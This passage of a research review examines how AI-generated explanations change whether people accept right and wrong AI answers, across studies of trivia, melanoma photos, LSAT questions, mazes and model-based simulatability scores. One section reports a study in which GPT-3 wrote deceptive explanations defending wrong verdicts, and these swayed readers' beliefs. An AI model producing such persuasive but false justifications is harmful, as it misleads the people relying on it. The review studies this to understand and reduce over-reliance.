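Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People rated 83.0% of one-sided explanations as helpful but only 56.5% of reasoning traces, although the trace is the text the model produced while working out its answer. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones (all counts are calculated from the paper's percentages). People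 were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had just rejected an answer might have called the trace unhelpful for that reason.

### Skin lesions and hospital cases

The AI was wrong half the time in both the general-knowledge experiment and the exam experiment. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested an AI that was right more often. In this study, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image classifier that got ten of them right. One group saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw a heat map of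 the areas that mattered most, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

Xu and colleagues report changes in accuracy, but these also show changes in acceptance because each photograph had only two possible answers. When the AI was wrong, anyone who answered correctly had rejected its answer, so each point of accuracy lost on those photographs is a point gained in acceptance of wrong answers. Compared with how often people gave the same answer unaided, seeing the prediction alone raised acceptance of right predictions by 8.6 points and of wrong ones by 14.6. Adding the written explanation brought these increases to 13.4 and 21.1 points, which are about 5 and 6.5 points higher. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers put the extra loss of accuracy from wrong predictions at 4.8 points (p = 0.035).

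Overall, people who read the text still improved the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction, because the AI was mostly right. The differences in overall accuracy between the types of explanation were not statistically significant. Heat maps and similar images fell between the prediction alone and the text, both in how much they helped when the AI was right and how much they hurt when it was wrong.

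The written explanations rarely invented anything. More often, they described an ambiguous feature in the way that suited the prediction. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text pointed out that its two halves didn't match. Someone without medical training can't know how much asymmetry is too much. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, low-quality text helped people more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news report on the study, that the public found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. That looks like a trust cue, since a vague explanation gives the reader little to check.

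Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors resist bad advice, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accuracy in this task doesn't measure how often the doctors accepted the AI's mistakes. The doctors had to name a disease from a photograph, with hundreds of possibilities, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one would show no change in accuracy.

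The same study has some better evidence. Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the doctors' task and counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was right. They were more common among students than among doctors, and less common among people with more experience of skin disease. But among doctors given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

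Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper, measured beliefs instead of choices. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. Students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o with or without clinical reasons, and then revised their numbers. They earned more for putting higher probability on the truth. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. When it was right, students who saw reasons put an average of 93.7% on the correct diagnosis, against 87.4% for students who saw only the advice. When it was wrong, the figures were 9.4% and 14.3%. (The size of these effects varies between the paper's abstract, text and tables, but the direction doesn't.)

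The harm was greatest among students who had started with the right diagnosis. Before seeing wrong advice, they gave that diagnosis a probability of 79.9%. This fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation, and to 21.3% after wrong advice with one.

Khanna and colleagues also asked how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' revisions. Suppose a student starts with a probability p on the diagnosis that the AI recommends. If the AI is right with probability μ and its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

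pμ ÷ [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4].

Because the AI was 73% accurate, a student who starts with 20% on each diagnosis should end up at 73% on the AI's choice. A student who ends up at 88% is treating the AI as if it were 88% accurate. The researchers inferred this implied accuracy from every revision. When the advice was correct and explained, students treated the AI as 88.2% accurate, which is 15.2 points too high.

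That figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the explanation accounts for only a small part of it. With correct advice and no explanation, students already treated the AI as 83.9% accurate, which was 10.9 points too high. Explanations raised this implied accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was correct and by 3.4 points, from 75.8% to 79.2%, when it was wrong.

The benchmark also slightly undervalues explanations, because it treats the recommended diagnosis as the only information students get from the AI. If reasons help students tell good advice from bad, students should give more weight to correct advice when it is explained, so the 4.3 points may be partly justified. But students also gave more weight to wrong advice when it was explained, and they should have given it less if the reasons were helping them in this way.

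### Puzzles and logic questions

On average, explanations that argued only for the AI's answer made people accept more wrong answers about general knowledge, exam problems and skin lesions. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which explanations seem to have helped people reject errors. Eighty university students each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. When it was right, students chose its answer 62.5% of the time if they saw only the answer, and 89.2% of the time if they also saw an explanation from a language model.

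For the AI's wrong answers, Cohen and colleagues report "recovery", the share of cases in which the student rejected the AI's answer and picked the correct one. With explanations, recovery rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Students could also reject the AI's answer and choose another wrong one, so these rates show only that they accepted at most 72.5% of the wrong answers without explanations and at most 52.5% with them. Without the exact acceptance rates, d′ and c can't be calculated. Still, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%, which people can't achieve just by agreeing with it more. Explanations by human LSAT experts did less well, with 68.3% agreement and 36.2% recovery.

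The results were different for visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 students on RAVEN, a set of pattern puzzles in which a person picks the missing panel from eight options, with the same mix of right and wrong AI answers. Students who read a language model's explanation chose its right answers 84.2% of the time and corrected its wrong ones 16.2% of the time. For students who instead saw the AI's probabilities for each option, the rates were 75.8% and 37.5%.

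Cohen and colleagues first presented this as proof that fluent explanations hide errors. In a later version of the paper, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they report that the differences in recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant. Recovery is also a demanding measure. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who distrusted the AI's answer would have failed to find the right one.

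The "paradox" of the original title comes from a smaller experiment, in which 27 students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answers at each step. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

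Reliance didn't rise here, although Cohen and colleagues describe explanations as raising both confidence and reliance. When the AI was right and a student had first disagreed with it, the student had the right answer 64.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 62.0% after seeing the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers stayed at 33.7%. Students may have had little reason to reconsider because they had just decided whether to switch. Showing the explanation with the answer, rather than afterwards, might produce a different result.

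It is unclear why explanations helped with logic but not with puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but have to translate text about shapes back into a picture. That would fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them. But the two experiments also used different models, and with 20 students per group, both were too small to settle the question.

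### Separating presence from content

None of these experiments has a placebic group, so when c falls, it isn't clear whether people responded to the presence of a reason or to its content.

Twenty-eight of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had given a different answer from Theta's when it offered no explanation, and one said that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Everyone in that experiment saw answers with and without explanations, so the unexplained ones may have looked worse by comparison. That can't be the only cause, because Palod and colleagues found almost the same fall in c with separate groups that each saw only one kind of answer.

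The two-sided explanations test whether the presence of an explanation is enough to make people accept more answers. Like the one-sided explanations, they put text next to the answer, but c stayed at about the level of the answer-only group. Either the presence of an explanation had no effect on these readers, or the arguments against the answer cancelled its effect. Similarly, people who read Kim and colleagues' contradictory explanations accepted no more wrong answers than people who read no explanation. The content of an explanation can evidently matter, at least when it argues against the answer.

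It's harder to say whether a more persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all of similar length. The researchers expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive.

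In the study by Marusich and colleagues, neutral explanations raised reliance above the level for predictions alone (p = 0.03). Ordinary persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect (p just under 0.09), and the effect tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The study shows the rates for right and wrong predictions only in a chart, but it reports that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. If so, c fell and d′ probably didn't rise.

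So an explanation doesn't have to be written to persuade for people to follow the AI. But this result doesn't show that people follow the AI just because an explanation is present, since the neutral explanations also gave reasons based on the person's details. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off and hidden any benefit of a stronger argument. Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust the AI in a way that most users can't.

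Adding a placebic group to Kim and colleagues' experiment would separate these possibilities. This group would read a paragraph of the same length as the real explanation, but it would restate the answer and say that the available evidence supported it. In the experiment, c was −0.61 for bare answers and −0.86 for explained ones. If c for the placebic group were also about −0.86, the presence of an explanation would be enough to account for the whole shift. If it were near −0.61, the content would be responsible. The difference in d′ between the placebic and the real explanations would measure how much the real ones helped people judge the answers.

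## When people read an explanation critically

In the experiments on general knowledge, exam problems and skin lesions, people accepted more wrong answers when an explanation argued for them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this is closer to a choice than a fixed reflex, and that people decide, often without noticing, whether an answer is worth checking. They point out that people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, and overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them.

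### Whether checking is worth the effort

Someone who gets an answer from an AI can accept it, which takes almost no effort, or can solve the problem alone or check the AI's work. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. They don't give a formula for this, but a simple one shows how it works. Suppose a reader believes the AI is right with probability p, a right answer is worth V, and checking costs C in effort but always leads to the right answer. Accepting is worth pV on average and checking is worth V − C, so checking is the better choice when

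(1 − p)V > C.

If p is 80%, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, and up to a fifth of a cent when it earns 1 cent.

An explanation that makes errors easier to find lowers C, which gives people more reason to check. An explanation that only makes the AI seem more reliable raises p, and raising p from 80% to 90% cuts the gain from checking from 10 cents to 5. So a trust cue can influence even people who weigh costs and benefits sensibly.

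Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot. The explanation was the AI's path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium 25 by 25 and hard 50 by 50. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and the second and third reused data from earlier studies.

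| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 340 | Maze size; path highlighted or absent | The path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | Path highlighted or written out in words | Less over-reliance with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the AI's mistake was (hard mazes) | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
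| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze (hard mazes) | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay offered for mazes with and without an explanation | People gave up more pay for a path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than a written one |

The researchers had expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too. Solving a small maze takes about as long as checking someone else's path through it, so the explanation saves little effort. But in a large maze, tracing a coloured line is much quicker than searching. People's overall accuracy also rose in the hard mazes, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were correct.

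The written path gave the same route as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), which readers had to match to the maze one word at a time. People accepted about as many wrong exits with it as with no explanation. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people more trusting, because the written path looked thorough and was tedious to check, so it should have increased over-reliance. It's also possible that some people checked the steps while others trusted them unread, and the two effects cancelled out.

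Only 15 people saw the version with the blue path, and the AI gave each of them just three wrong suggestions. Still, none of them accepted the exit it suggested when the mistake was that obvious.

These studies show that people will use a checkable explanation when it saves them enough work. They can't show how often real explanations are checkable, because every wrong path contained a visible flaw. A language model can defend a wrong answer with an argument that has no obvious flaw.

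### Explanations that readers can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze path to a solution of a hard computational problem, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection in turn.

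When checking is that easy, even a poor AI can help. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see exactly when it is right. Someone who gets 80% right alone can accept the AI's answer when it is right and sort the other images unaided, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy.

A list of feature weights is less useful for checking an answer than a path through a maze. Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows how much the person's age and previous arrests contributed. A reader can learn from this how the AI reached its prediction, but not whether the prediction is true. The list may expose a gross mistake, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis could still be correct, so the reader has to examine the case without the AI's help.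 Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer.

Small changes to a task can also leave people unable to check the answer. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, a path to one exit proves little, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

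Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. They also classed written reasons for law-school logic questions as unverifiable, and Cohen and colleagues later found that such reasons raised students' accuracy well above the AI's. Whether an argument can be checked probably depends on the argument and the reader, which fits Fok and Weld's view that verifiability is a matter of degree.

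Fok and Weld also object to treating every accepted error as a failure of judgment. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. In the formula above, p is so high that checking is rarely worth the effort. We therefore can't tell from the rate of over-reliance alone whether readers were careless or made a reasonable decision.

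Putting the evidence next to the answer also makes checking easier. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, 208 people could open two source documents with a click, and 64% opened both for every claim. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. People with no explanation used 72.8% of right verdicts and 35.5% of wrong ones. Those who saw an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% and 39.5%, and those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty used 71.4% and 32.1%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and d′ comes to about 1.0 in all three, far higher than in the general-knowledge and exam experiments.

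Explanations did reduce checking. In the group without them, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. The comparison may understate the effect of having an explanation, because the "no explanation" group saw a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty, which is close to a placebic explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints this experiment and adds no separate data on reliance.

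### When the answer itself is unclear

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite of the maze result. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against it. The analysis covers 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

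The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the five answers are equally popular. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

For easy biographies, highlights made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and for the hardest biographies, people accepted wrong answers slightly more often with highlights. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the interaction between highlights and difficulty was only just significant (p = 0.039), and highlights made no significant difference at any level of difficulty to how far the AI moved people from their unaided answers.

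The two results fit together once "hard" has a clear meaning. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one definite answer, and a path lets anyone check it. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession. Highlights show which words influenced the AI, and a reader who has no firm answer of their own has nothing to compare them with. The formula needs one more term for this, the probability q that checking will catch an error:

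(1 − p)qV > C.

For an ambiguous biography, q is small, so checking isn't worth much even if it is quick and a lot is at stake.

People's effort also changes during an experiment. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave 47 people 50 biographies each, in ten blocks with one wrong AI prediction per block. Over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, time per biography fell from about 25 seconds to about 11. Many experiments on AI advice give people 20 to 50 tasks in a row, so some of the over-reliance they report may come from tired or bored participants.

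But people who did the blocks in ten separate sessions, at least an hour apart, were no less over-reliant overall. Some of them found the repeated sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have helped them concentrate. They may also have come to trust the AI more over time, which would raise p, whereas fatigue would raise C. The experiment had too few participants to distinguish between these possibilities.

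### Making people think before they see advice

Designers can make it harder for people to skip checking an explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. The AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three "cognitive forcing" designs withheld the advice until people had committed to an answer, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button.

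When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. People without the AI did better on these photographs, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time.

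Across all photographs, accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing designs (57%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the photographs, these averages imply that forcing lowered acceptance of its right answers from about 72% to about 67%. On those rough figures, people became somewhat better at judging the AI's answers (d′ rose from 0.22 to 0.49) and also more reluctant to accept them (c rose from −0.47 to −0.19).

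Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings differed less than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust (3.72 versus 3.91) and in wanting to use the system (3.62 versus 3.78) were not significant. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped everyone get better at spotting the right ingredient, but they significantly improved the full decision only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

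### Deceptive explanations with faulty logic

People respond to the content of a written explanation even without a maze path or a forced delay. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people for *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, the person saw an AI's verdict that the statement was true or false and could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model. An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong verdict.

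The main results come from the 589 people who rated news headlines. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), gives only this smaller number. The other participants rated trivia, and at least one trivia example is mislabeled. The statement "the black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, is labeled deceptive.

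Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards "definitely false" but three points towards "definitely true", so a deceptive explanation can shift the rating further.

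Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, so the verdict wouldn't follow even if everything in the explanation were true. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid (by 0.35 points, p = 0.02), so at least some of them noticed that the reasons didn't support the verdict. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking didn't significantly protect people either. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation, so people's confidence that they can check an answer is a poor guide to whether they can.

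### What a stand-in for human readers would need to represent

Explanations should act most strongly as trust cues when checking takes a lot of effort, little is at stake, readers couldn't recognise an error anyway, and the AI already seems reliable. They should have little effect when a mistake is obvious or a wrong decision would have serious consequences. The evidence for effort and stakes comes mainly from one team's maze experiments, and the evidence for ambiguity comes from one experiment with a borderline result. None of these studies varied effort, stakes and ability together using explanations from a language model.

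A model that stands in for people would have to reproduce their limits as well as their reasoning. People may skim a long reasoning trace and miss a contradiction near the end, whereas a language model processes all of it, so a researcher might need to restrict what the model is given or how much it can reason before deciding. A bonus gives people a reason to check, but a model told about the same bonus in a prompt loses nothing by answering carelessly. The model's knowledge also has to match the audience's, because a model that can solve the exam problems itself will catch errors that most people can't. And if it judges each answer in a fresh conversation, its judgments can't change through boredom or growing trust over 50 tasks, as a person's might.

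The maze studies could test such a model. To pass, it would have to accept fewer wrong exits in hard mazes when given a highlighted path, but about as many with a written path as with none. A model that checks every written step would fail, because it would catch mistakes that people miss.

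## How a model student scores an explanation

A trained student only has to predict what another model will do. Nobody shows it a suggested exit, so it could not take the maze test. An explanation scores well if it makes the student's predictions more accurate, a property researchers call simulatability. Early tests of simulatability used people, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recounts, and language models have recently replaced them.

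### One teacher and two students

Pruthi and colleagues developed their method because popular ways of highlighting important words disagree with each other. They ran seven of these methods on the same film-review classifier and compared the top 10% of words each picked. Most pairs of methods had less than 30% of these words in common. LIME, one of the best known, shared 11% to 16% with the others, compared with the 10% expected from picking words at random.

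Their test compares two students of the same design. The first trains only on the teacher's labels and the second also gets the marked words, but neither sees any marks when it labels new examples. The share of new examples on which a student agrees with the teacher is its *simulation accuracy*:

A(S, T) = E[1{S(x) = T(x)}]

Here x is a new example, and S(x) and T(x) are the labels that the student and the teacher give it. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and E takes the average over new examples. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students:

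value = A(S with explanations, T) − A(S with labels only, T)

If the first student agrees with the teacher on 80% of new reviews and the second on 86%, the explanations score 6 percentage points. Neither formula uses the correct labels.

The method has a loophole, because an "explanation" that listed all the teacher's weights would let a student copy the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues try to close it by allowing only explanations that people could understand, such as marked words, and by including students built differently from the teacher.

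### How highlights enter training

An ordinary classifier can't use marked words, so Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of building them into its training. The first, attention regularisation, works for students with an attention mechanism, which gives every word a weight. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, it adds a penalty for the gap between the student's attention weights and a target that spreads the weight evenly over the marked words. The second, multitask learning, trains the student to predict the marks as well as the label. The two tasks share most of the student's parameters, so learning one can help with the other.

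To check that students can learn from good explanations, Pruthi and colleagues first used human teachers, who had labelled film reviews and marked the passages that would encourage someone to see the film or discourage them from seeing it. With 600 reviews to learn from, a student matched the human labels 75.5% of the time without the marks and 81.5% when it used them through attention regularisation. Multitask learning didn't help until the student had more reviews. When the researchers erased marks at random, simulation accuracy fell as the share of missing marks rose (a correlation of −0.72), so the score is sensitive to at least this crude kind of damage.

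The value of an explanation also depends on how much other training data the student has. In a question-answering task, explanations that linked phrases in a question to phrases in a passage raised the student's score by 7.9 points when it had 250 examples, by 2.9 points when it had 4,000, and not at all when it had 16,000. With enough labels, a student can learn the teacher's behaviour without explanations. An explanation's score therefore measures how much faster the student learns with it, and researchers can make the same explanations look valuable or worthless by changing the size of the training set.

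### Scores for different highlights

In the main experiment, a teacher based on BERT (an early language model) classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. Each method marked a tenth of the words. The table gives simulation accuracy for a BERT student trained with attention regularisation and an LSTM (an older type of network) student trained with multitask learning.

| Marked words | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | LSTM, 4,000 reviews |
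| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Code for the label | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

LIME changes the words in a review and fits a simple model to the teacher's responses. Integrated gradients track how the teacher's output changes as the input goes from blank to complete. The attention method marks the words the teacher weighted most. It did best overall, adding 1.4 to 2.6 points for students based on BERT or its larger version. LIME gave little or no improvement for the BERT student in the table.

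The "code" marks the first tenth of the review if the label is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. The BERT student had no marks at test time and did much worse than if it had never seen any, because it had learned to concentrate on the opening of each review. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their method resists this kind of cheating.

The LSTM results are less reassuring, because random marks raised that student's accuracy by 4.7 points and the code raised it by 6.3, nearly as much as attention did. The paper doesn't mark either gain as statistically significant, and with 8,000 reviews both shrank to about a point or less. Still, a student may benefit from practising a second task, whatever the marks contain. Random marks are therefore a better baseline than no marks, for the same reason that experiments on people need a placebic group.

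The ranking of the methods was fairly stable. The rankings from different pairs of students and training methods had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.95 when only the settings of one type of student changed. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student and, where possible, checking the results with the people who will use the explanations.

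### The same test with people

Pruthi and colleagues ran such a check. Thirty crowdworkers each read 60 film reviews, 40 of them with highlights, and guessed how the teacher had labelled the other 20. The teacher was usually right, so people could have scored well just by judging the reviews themselves. To prevent this, the researchers chose the reviews so that the teacher had mislabelled half of them.

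People who had studied random highlights guessed the teacher's label 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant. Valerie Chen and colleagues were referring to these results when they wrote in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that people and model students differed significantly.

The human results are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Each group had ten people, and judging by the reported p-values, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than ten percentage points. The best highlights helped the BERT students by less than three points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people and models rank highlights alike. It also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of them helped people.

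### No answer to accept or reject

Even a large and precise study of this kind would have measured how well people predict a model, and people who predict a model well can still rely on it too much. Over-reliance can occur only when a reader is offered an answer that is either right or wrong and can accept or reject it. The trained-student test meets none of these conditions. During training, both students receive the teacher's label as the target and are trained to reproduce it whether or not it is correct. During the test, they see a new example with no label or explanation.

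If researchers replaced the BERT student with a model that believes every claim followed by "because", its credulity would not affect the score, since the student receives no claims or reasons when it has to make a decision. The test therefore doesn't measure over-reliance, so it can't show that the student's over-reliance is low. For the same reason, researchers can't calculate d′ or c from it.

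The score counts agreement with the teacher as a success even when the teacher is wrong, where agreement could be seen as over-reliance. A student that judged every review correctly would agree with the teacher on only 93.5% of reviews, because the teacher mislabels the other 6.5%. The best BERT student in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment agreed on 96.6%, so it must have reproduced the teacher's errors on at least 3.1% of reviews, which is nearly half of those errors. Its counterpart without explanations agreed on 94.9%, so it must have reproduced them on at least 1.4%.

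That is the right way to count if the aim is to know how the teacher behaves. A person who can tell that a classifier will mistake a sarcastic review for praise is well placed to overrule it. But people can distinguish "the model will call this positive" from "this is positive", and they over-rely on the model when they infer the second from the first. The student gives a single label, which could mean either.

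A placebic explanation such as "because the algorithm calculated it" would score roughly zero, like the admissions committee's generic reason. It would still score roughly zero if the same words made people accept more wrong answers.

Researchers could also have the student decide which answers to accept, as a reader would, by showing it some of the teacher's right and wrong answers with explanations attached.

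### Training explanations to suit the student

Once explanations have a score, it is possible to train them to raise it. Pruthi and colleagues suggested this, and Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, worked out how. Their starting point is that a modern language model has many attention "heads", each with its own weights for the words in a text. The film-review classifier in their experiments has 48. Their explainer combines the heads into one highlight:

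highlight = softmax(λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₄₈s₄₈)

Each s is a list of one head's scores for the words, each λ sets how much that head counts, and softmax turns the total into weights that add up to 1. The λs are the only part of the explainer that changes during training. The teacher stays fixed because the explanation should describe how it already behaves.

Training alternates between two levels. At the inner level, the student takes a step towards matching the teacher's labels and highlights. At the outer level, the researchers measure how badly the student predicts the teacher's labels on other examples, without highlights, and adjust the λs in the direction that would have reduced this error. To find that direction, they calculate how different highlights would have changed what the student learned. Training a new student from start to finish for every adjustment would take far too long,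 so they look only one step ahead and keep the same student throughout.

With 500 film reviews to learn from, students agreed with the teacher 81.7% of the time without highlights, 84.8% with the best ready-made highlights and 91.5% with the trained ones. With 2,000 reviews, the figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 92.8%. The gains were much smaller when students sorted photographs into 100 categories. Trained highlights raised agreement there from 81.2% to 83.1% with the smallest training set and from 85.2% to 86.0% with the largest.

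Integrated gradients ranked second, behind attention, for Pruthi and colleagues' BERT student. In Fernandes and colleagues' new experiment, they lowered agreement from 83.4% to 81.8% with 1,000 reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because they gave the student scores for every word, not just a list of the top ones. A detail of how the student receives an explanation can evidently determine whether it looks helpful or harmful.

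Fernandes and colleagues also asked whether the trained highlights resemble human ones. For the photographs, three volunteers ranked four unlabelled highlights by how well each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The trained highlights ranked first by a wide margin. Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its utility (whether it helps them reach a goal, such as a better decision). The volunteers' rankings are evidence only about plausibility. If plausible highlights make people readier to accept an answer, this training could unintentionally strengthen a trust cue, but the study did not have people make decisions that could reveal this effect. Fernandes and colleagues also advise caution about judging explanations by simulability alone.

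Later work applies similar rewards to written explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling (2025)* rewards a teacher for text that makes a student model more likely to produce the correct solution. This reward alone can't distinguish an explanation that leads the student through the problem from one that makes the solution more probable without a logical path to it. A second term therefore rewards text to which the student assigns high probability given the question. The target here is the correct solution rather than the teacher's behaviour, but the student still has no proposed answer to reject.

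### Giving a model what a participant would see

Chen and colleagues wanted a cheap way to choose which explanations to test in a human study. Their method, SimEvals, trains a model (the "agent") on the same information that a human participant would get, including the explanations, and then tests it on new cases with their explanations. The explanations can therefore reveal the answers during testing, a problem that Pruthi and colleagues had avoided. In one task, the LIME explanation included LIME's own estimate of the prediction of the model being explained, which is close to giving the agent the answer.

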